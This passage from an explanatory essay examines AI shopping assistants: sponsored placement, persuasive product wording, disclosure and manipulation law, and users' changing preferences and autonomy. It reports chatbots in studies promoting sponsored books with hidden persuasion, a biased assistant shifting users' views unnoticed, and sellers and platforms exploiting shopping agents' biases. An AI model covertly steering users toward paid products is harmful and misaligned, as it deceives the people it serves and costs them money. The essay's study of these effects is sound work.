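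They did this because the usual measure, how often a sentence wins the choice, can't distinguish between sentences that always win. Six of the sentences and phrasings they tried won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On a $100 product, the agent's user might overpay by less than $2 because of one and by more than $21 because of another.

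Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 people have bought may well be a safer choice, and a human shopper would take that into account. But one of the largest premiums came from wording alone. One product page gave the share of buyers who keep the product, and the other gave the share who return it. Both described the same return rate, so the user paid more for no added benefit.

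The order of products can distort such tests as well as purchases. If the tester keeps swapping two products, an agent that always takes the first option will choose each one half the time and appear indifferent. Buecheler and colleagues left one small model out of their comparisons between models because its choices depended mainly on position. Most of the models they used are now old, and the sentences were tested on product cards without reviews or photographs.

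Newer models can still be swayed. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on questions they answered using comparison articles from the web. Persuasive framing in the articles shifted every model's ranking of the products. Such framing reaches even users who never visit a shop's own pages. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting always bought the best product in a plain test shop, but did so only 63.3% of the time once the shop added sponsored placements. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60.

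That contrasts with the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study, who hardly responded to placement. The tasks were very different, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that delegating a purchase protects the buyer from paid placement. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) suggest that displayed attributes may matter more than placement to AI shoppers, and that an agent's tendency to favor high positions depends on how it is configured.

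The two influences can also reinforce each other. Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which a platform learns to exploit agents' biases through its ranking while sellers, without coordinating with the platform, learn to do so through their descriptions. Together they harmed consumers more than twice as much as they would have if the two strategies had not interacted. The ranking determines which products appear in the positions the agent's biases favour, and the descriptions determine how often the agent then buys. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests that testing rankings and product pages separately would underestimate the harm.

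### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad and to show on whose behalf it appears and why this user is seeing it. These duties add to the Act's rules about explaining rankings. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear and conspicuous disclosure under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, including those that deceive by omission. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has applied Section 5 to rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. An assistant that recommends a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship could also violate Section 5, unless the company discloses it elsewhere on the screen.

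Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

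The hidden persuasion that Salvi and colleagues studied plausibly meets every condition except the last, significant harm, because ending up with the wrong $7 novel does a person little harm. A chatbot that persuades someone in financial trouble to take out a predatory loan is much more likely to meet them all.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. That definition clearly covers a marketplace of sellers' listings, though a chatbot that writes its own answers fits it less easily. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that fall under the EU's older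 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers most selling to consumers.

The directive may therefore matter more for a shopping assistant than either of the newer laws does. It treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to lead the average consumer to buy something they wouldn't otherwise have bought. A 2019 amendment also banned search results that don't disclose paid ads or payment for a higher ranking.

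The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 25, so the FTC relies on Section 5 here too. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so many slightly overpriced purchases might qualify under Section 5 even if none of them would meet the AI Act's harm threshold.

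### Disclosure against the evidence

Most of these rules rely on telling people about the advertiser. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, though the true effect could plausibly be a fall of up to about 12 points. Even that would leave the share at 49%, far above the 27% who chose a sponsored book after neutral descriptions. The group with labels took part some weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison slightly less secure. But "sponsored" labels also did not change choices in Human and Jones's simulated headphone shop.

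People in the labelled group may have noticed the labels despite their low detection scores. The researchers asked whether the system had been biased, and someone can read "Sponsored" beside a book and still take the chatbot's praise for honest advice. A label shows that someone paid for the placement, but not that the paragraph beneath it, or the faint praise for the other four books, is part of the ad.

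Labelled persuasion, which satisfies at least the basic duty to disclose, led 55.5% of people to a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% for hidden persuasion, which disclosure rules forbid. The chatbots that had to hide their purpose wrote with more restraint, mainly by describing the unsponsored books more fully, so they steered fewer people. A company that adds labels and tells its model to sell as hard as it can would therefore comply better with disclosure law and steer more of its customers. Labels may still be worth requiring, because they more than tripled the detection score compared with hidden persuasion. People who use the same assistant every week might also learn to discount what it says about labelled products, though a single-session experiment can't test that.

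When an agent buys for a user, the user sees a disclosure only if the agent passes it on. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item in a tool's results carry a standard annotation stating the advertiser, the reason for its selection and the commercial relationship, which the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes. They found that the companies running the tools insert most of the ads whose origin they could trace, so a rule covering only advertising networks would miss those ads. The annotation would ensure that the user sees a label, but the agent would still have read the ad before choosing.

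The results from the neutral chat group suggest a more effective remedy. Its chatbot put sponsored books first but had no instructions to promote them, and people chose them only slightly more often than chance. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial objectives. ChatGPT's ads already roughly follow this approach. An audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that the ads appear below the response, separate from the text the model generates. In a report presented in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard goes further. She would have policymakers ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. The results on labels are a reason to prefer the first option.

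Regulators would then have to check that the separation is real. Reading the system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour laptop B but not a preference for B that the model acquired in training. An auditor could find both by assigning sponsorship at random, as the book experiment did. If the shop's assistant recommends B more often when B carries the higher commission than when A does, with the same shoppers and the same laptops, the commission is influencing the advice.

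## Net effect: do assisted users choose better, and can they still choose for themselves?

An assistant with no commercial aim can still change what its user wants, which makes it hard to tell whether it has helped. In the laptop example, questions about working on trains led the user to weigh price and battery life equally and buy B instead of A. B scored 0.2 points lower than A by the old weights but 0.5 points higher by the new ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied preferences alone don't show whether a system has respected its users or shaped what they want.

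### Earlier, later or considered preferences

People often have good reasons to outgrow their preferences, so a user's earlier preferences can be a poor standard for judging an assistant, even though it hadn't yet influenced them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

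We could instead use the preferences the user would have developed without the assistant. This allows for ordinary growth, but Carroll and colleagues object that it leaves out helping people improve further, which may be the purpose of an educational assistant.

Later preferences at least belong to someone who has lived with the choice. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that people should be better off as judged by themselves, relies on these later preferences. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a worry about this standard that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised. Suppose someone slightly prefers a child-free life but would bond so strongly with an adopted child that they would come to prefer being a parent. If the government nudges them into adopting, they will be glad of it afterwards, but only because adopting changed what they value.

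The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a more extreme case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Someone devoted to their spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that painlessly replaces all these attachments with other desires. If the new desires were easier to satisfy, judging by later preferences would favour taking the pill. Later preferences can also fail to give a stable answer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a person who would rather be single if they married and would rather be married if they stayed single.

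Requiring approval both before and after the choice doesn't solve the problem either. Pettigrew describes someone who now rates life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. As a parent, they would rate the same two lives at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward it meets the requirement, even though it moves them from a life they would value at 120 to one they would value at only 12.

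Pettigrew's solution is to average a person's ratings over time, giving some weight to the present self and some to the future one. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, the two lives score

parenthood: 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99

child-free life: 120

The second figure stays at 120 because this person's values won't change if they have no child. Pettigrew repeats the calculation from the later self's point of view and accepts a nudge only if it passes both times.

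The same method applies to the laptops. If the assistant doesn't ask about trains, the weights stay the same and the user values A at 6.8. If it does ask, the user buys B, which is worth 6.6 by the old weights and 7.0 by the new ones. B scores 6.7 beforehand, when the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, and 6.9 afterwards, when the new self does. The steering fails Pettigrew's test because B scores lower than A beforehand and higher afterwards. Finding laptop C passes because C is worth 7.4 at both times.

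However, an assistant could use this test to justify almost any change by making users enthusiastic enough about the result, unless they gave their future selves very little weight. In Pettigrew's example, the person who would come to love being a parent now rates parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 afterwards. The weighted average for parenthood is 38, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge them to adopt. Any later rating above 24 would have been enough. The method also works only if a point means the same to both selves and people have decided how much each self counts. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people haven't, even for something as ordinary as a pension.

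*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls serving users' considered preferences a partial solution to the problem of choosing between their earlier and later ones. It works if the user's underlying preferences stay the same and only their knowledge improves. But well-informed preferences can also change, leaving the user with one considered preference this year and another next year. Voorhoeve makes a related objection to defining welfare as the satisfaction of considered preferences. People care about which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which ones are good to have. Someone who admires frugality may later come to see it as meanness, without having been ignorant or confused at either time. Testing whether a choice survives new framings wouldn't settle which preference to serve, because both views might be stable.

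Carroll and colleagues say that picking one set of preferences as the correct one is a moral decision, and that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right answer. They note that a different story with the same mathematics can reverse our intuitions. For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until the system converts him, but the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until a coach gets them to enjoy it.

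### Ratings when the right choice is known

Researchers can avoid this problem by paying people more for the better choice. This wasn't possible in the drug insurance trial, because the value of its advice depended on how much an extra star of quality was worth to each person. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) set the payoffs themselves and tested one of the simplest forms of assistance, the average star rating.

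The 2,279 participants in the United States were either under 30 or over 50. Each started with £2.50 and could either keep it by doing a dull counting task or pay £1.70 for one of two ten-question quizzes about celebrities. Each correct answer earned £0.45, so participants needed four to come out ahead.

In one version, everybody had the same "taste", because one quiz was easier for both age groups. People in a pretest earned £3.90 on the easy quiz and £2.40 on the hard one. In the other version, each quiz suited one generation. Older people earned £4.00 on theirs and £2.38 on the younger people's quiz, and younger people's results were nearly the reverse.

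People who saw ratings took part one at a time, in separate markets of 30 with equal numbers from each age group. The table compares only the last 15 people in each market, who had more ratings available than the first 15, with people who had no help.

| Help offered | Change in earnings | Change in share picking their better quiz, among quiz buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, same tastes | +£0.43 | +42 points |
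| Average ratings, different tastes | −£0.04 (could be chance) | −6 points (could be chance) |
| Ratings shown by age group, different tastes | +£0.35 | +19 points |
| Average ratings hidden until a quiz had five, different tastes | −£0.05 (could be chance) | +5 points (could be chance) |
| Personal recommendation, different tastes | +£0.31 | +43 points |

Average ratings raised earnings by about 14% when tastes were the same, but had no detectable effect on average earnings when tastes differed. The experiment would probably have detected an average effect of £0.29 or more, so a smaller gain or loss remains possible.

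An average rating can mislead people whose tastes differ from those of earlier buyers. Suppose two quizzes each have four ratings, three from young people and one from an older person, and everyone gives five stars to the quiz that suits their age group and three to the other. The quiz that suits young people averages 4.5 stars, and the one that suits older people averages 3.5. An older person who follows the ratings will pick the wrong quiz and can expect to earn £1.62 less.

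In the experiment, each extra star in favour of the young people's quiz raised young participants' earnings by £0.77. It seemed to lower older participants' earnings by £0.19, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that they lost money. There is good evidence that the extra stars helped young participants relative to older ones, though Bohren and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis before collecting the data.

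The size of the gain with shared tastes depends partly on how the quizzes were labelled. They were called "Blue" and "Yellow", and most buyers who saw no ratings picked Blue. Blue happened to be the hard quiz, so only 32% of these buyers picked the easy one. If the experimenters had swapped the colours, ratings would have had fewer mistakes to correct.

The software based its personal recommendations on age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, but in practice it recommended the quiz for each person's age group, and 91% of people followed the recommendation. Most shoppers' tastes are harder to predict from one fact. Among people who took the quiz that suited them, those with a recommendation earned about £0.40 less than those who had seen ratings by age group. Bohren and colleagues suggest that this happened because the software had learned only from people who chose to buy a quiz, so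 it couldn't learn who should keep their money. A direct check didn't support this explanation, but a shop's assistant could easily have the same problem if its training data came only from customers who bought something.

Because its payoffs are fixed, this experiment has a right answer but doesn't test preference change. Bohren and colleagues measure welfare by earnings and set aside any enjoyment of the quizzes. A rating can change which quiz people expect to do well on, but they want more money before and after they see it. This is like learning that laptop A's battery deserves a 4, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the user's weights moving to 0.5 each. The experiment therefore shows that assistance can improve choices when the information suits the person receiving it, but not whether a change in what people want is an improvement.

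### Delegating is also a choice

People may have reasons to choose for themselves even if an assistant would choose better. Of the three kinds of reasons Gal discusses for valuing human choice, one is efficiency, which often favours the assistant because it is faster and can find cheaper or better products. But she adds that the ability to decide may weaken without practice, so leaving shopping to software could make people's decisions worse in other parts of life. She asks whether there should be a minimum age for using such assistants.

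Making choices also shapes a person's identity and gives them a sense of meaning and responsibility, though it can be a burden. In the liberal political tradition, control over one's own life is valuable whatever the results. Gal asks whether people who want to direct their own lives must make every decision or can make the major ones and delegate the rest. In some matters, such as choosing a partner or voting, making the choice oneself may matter more than getting the best outcome.

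Some experiments suggest that choosing affects how people feel about the result. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017), a self-described speculative review, cites evidence that people get more satisfaction from products bought for pleasure when they choose for themselves than when an expert chooses for them. In one experiment, nursing home residents became more alert and active after staff told them they were responsible for their own well-being and gave them a plant to look after. But when a choice involves difficult trade-offs, people can be less satisfied with a product than if they had received it without choosing.

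This evidence is mainly about whether people feel in control. An assistant could preserve that feeling by offering three laptops and letting the user pick, even if its questions had already determined which one the user would prefer. People could also feel they lacked control when an assistant served their preferences perfectly.

Gal uses the term "choice paradox" for the fact that handing decisions to an algorithm is itself a choice. Anyone who values people's choices has some reason to respect this one. But people may not consider the long-term effects when they decide to delegate. Suppose someone lets an agent order their groceries every week for five years. Saving 20 minutes makes sense each week, but they never decide to lose track of what food costs or what else they might enjoy. Gal describes this as a conflict between satisfying short-term preferences efficiently and keeping the long-term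 ability to form preferences. The paradox gives us a reason not to forbid delegation, but it doesn't show that people who delegate can still go back to deciding for themselves.

### Easy, hard and transformative choices

How much a person can sensibly delegate also depends on the kind of choice. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, distinguishes between easy, hard and transformative choices. He assumes a rational user and an AI that draws correct conclusions from the available data.

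A choice is easy in Villiger's sense if the user can, in principle, rank the options by their expected value, even if this takes some work. Most laptop purchases are easy in this sense. An assistant can save time on such choices and make the user's beliefs more accurate. It is rational to stop searching once finding a better option is unlikely to be worth the extra effort, so someone might reasonably watch the first good film that Netflix recommends.

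However, Villiger notes that this sensible habit can reinforce the feedback loop between predictions and tastes. Repeated exposure tends to make people like things more, so a viewer who keeps accepting moderately enjoyable recommendations may come to prefer films of that kind.

In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in calling such options "on a par". Slightly improving one option can show the difference. A user whose weight on price is exactly 4/7 values laptops A and B equally, so a small discount on A would make them prefer A. Someone torn between becoming a physician and a philosopher would probably still be torn if one career paid slightly more.

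Villiger thinks people can resolve such a choice by committing to a reason, such as wanting to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being. A chatbot can help them find a reason, or even suggest one, but they must recognise it and adopt it as their own, because simply doing what the chatbot says isn't commitment.

Software that learns from behaviour will have trouble identifying hard choices. If someone commits to tennis when tennis and football are on a par, they will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had always preferred it. An assistant that infers such a preference may recommend only tennis and deprive the person of a chance to decide. Villiger suggests that software could flag possible cases of parity, for example when the options involve different kinds of value and neither clearly dominates.

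His account works best if the assistant has no stake in the outcome, which his assumption of ideal conditions allows. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments also gave readers reasons that fitted their tastes, but did so to promote sponsored titles. A reader could sincerely adopt such a reason without knowing why the chatbot offered it.

A transformative choice leads to an experience whose value people can learn only by having it, and it may also change what they value. The standard example is becoming a parent. Villiger considers the personalised patient preference predictor, a proposed tool that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment they would want. For a decision about parenthood, such a tool could use data from people similar to the user, but its prediction would then be based on those people's values. It could instead use the user's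 own writing, but the user has never been a parent, so they wrote it without knowing what parenthood would be worth to them.

Villiger concludes that AI can't make a transformative choice rational in the strict sense of maximising the user's own expected value. That conclusion depends on Paul's view, which several philosophers dispute, that people can't learn this value from others. A prospective parent might still do better with a good forecast than with none. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle how much weight to give their present and future values, the same question Pettigrew faces.

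### Competence and values over time

An assistant that handles easy choices well may still affect people's ability to choose later. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that decision support can undermine two parts of autonomy, competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to make informed judgements in a given field, and authenticity requires that the values behind those judgements are really one's own.

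Competence can suffer immediately because AI systems give few signs that they are failing, so people don't know when to question a recommendation. It can also decline over time through lack of practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI, and auditors who, after working mainly with support software, were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience.

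These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how much skill people lose by using assistants. The financial professionals described their own decline, and the auditors may have differed in other ways, such as the firms they worked for. In another study, students wrote more generic comments on one another's work after an AI tool was taken away. But Buijsman and colleagues compare those comments with the ones students wrote with the tool, and a drop between the two shows only that the tool was useful. Evidence of lost skill would require the students to do worse than similar students who had never used it. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a case of deskilling, since the study didn't examine long-term use.

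Losing a skill isn't always bad. A programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may not mind if they produce better code with an assistant. Few people would miss the ability to compare 400 phone contracts by hand. The loss matters more if they can no longer tell whether the assistant has picked a reasonable contract.

Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a basic condition for authenticity, that people should in principle be able to become aware that their values have changed. Otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits their deeper commitments. In one experiment they cite, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it, and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to move toward the assistant's bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who classified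 medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors in a second task without it.

Both experiments measured only short-term effects. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesise that repeated use would produce larger and more lasting shifts. People who copy an AI's errors when assessing medical images have changed their judgements, but not necessarily their values.

The awareness condition also seems too strict if applied literally, because people pick up many tastes from friends without noticing, and we don't usually call those tastes inauthentic. But it suggests a practical safeguard. An assistant could record the weights it has inferred and tell the laptop buyer that battery life now counts for 0.5, up from 0.4 last year. The buyer could then ask what had changed, though they would judge the change by their new weights.

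To protect competence, Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI separate tasks, because people find it hard to stay attentive when their only job is to catch rare errors. In one breast cancer screening study, a radiologist and an AI each examined the images independently, and either could refer the patient for further tests. This made screening more efficient and more sensitive, and it kept the radiologist in practice. Shoppers who pick a favourite before they see a recommendation would also stay in practice at choosing.

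None of the studies described here provides the long-term evidence needed to assess these worries. The experiments with sleep reminders and alternative feed rankings followed people for months, but neither tested whether participants had become worse at choosing without help. Häubl and Murray's finding about later unaided choices doesn't show what happens after years of use.

A better test would randomly assign some people to use a shopping assistant for a year while others shopped without one, and then have both groups choose laptops unaided. The options could include the decoy, E, which costs the same as B but has a worse battery. If the assisted group picked E over B more often, it would have lost skill. If it avoided E but chose B over A more often, with the same information about both, its weights would probably have changed. A second test, after some months without an assistant for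 either group, would show whether the skill returned and whether the new weights lasted.
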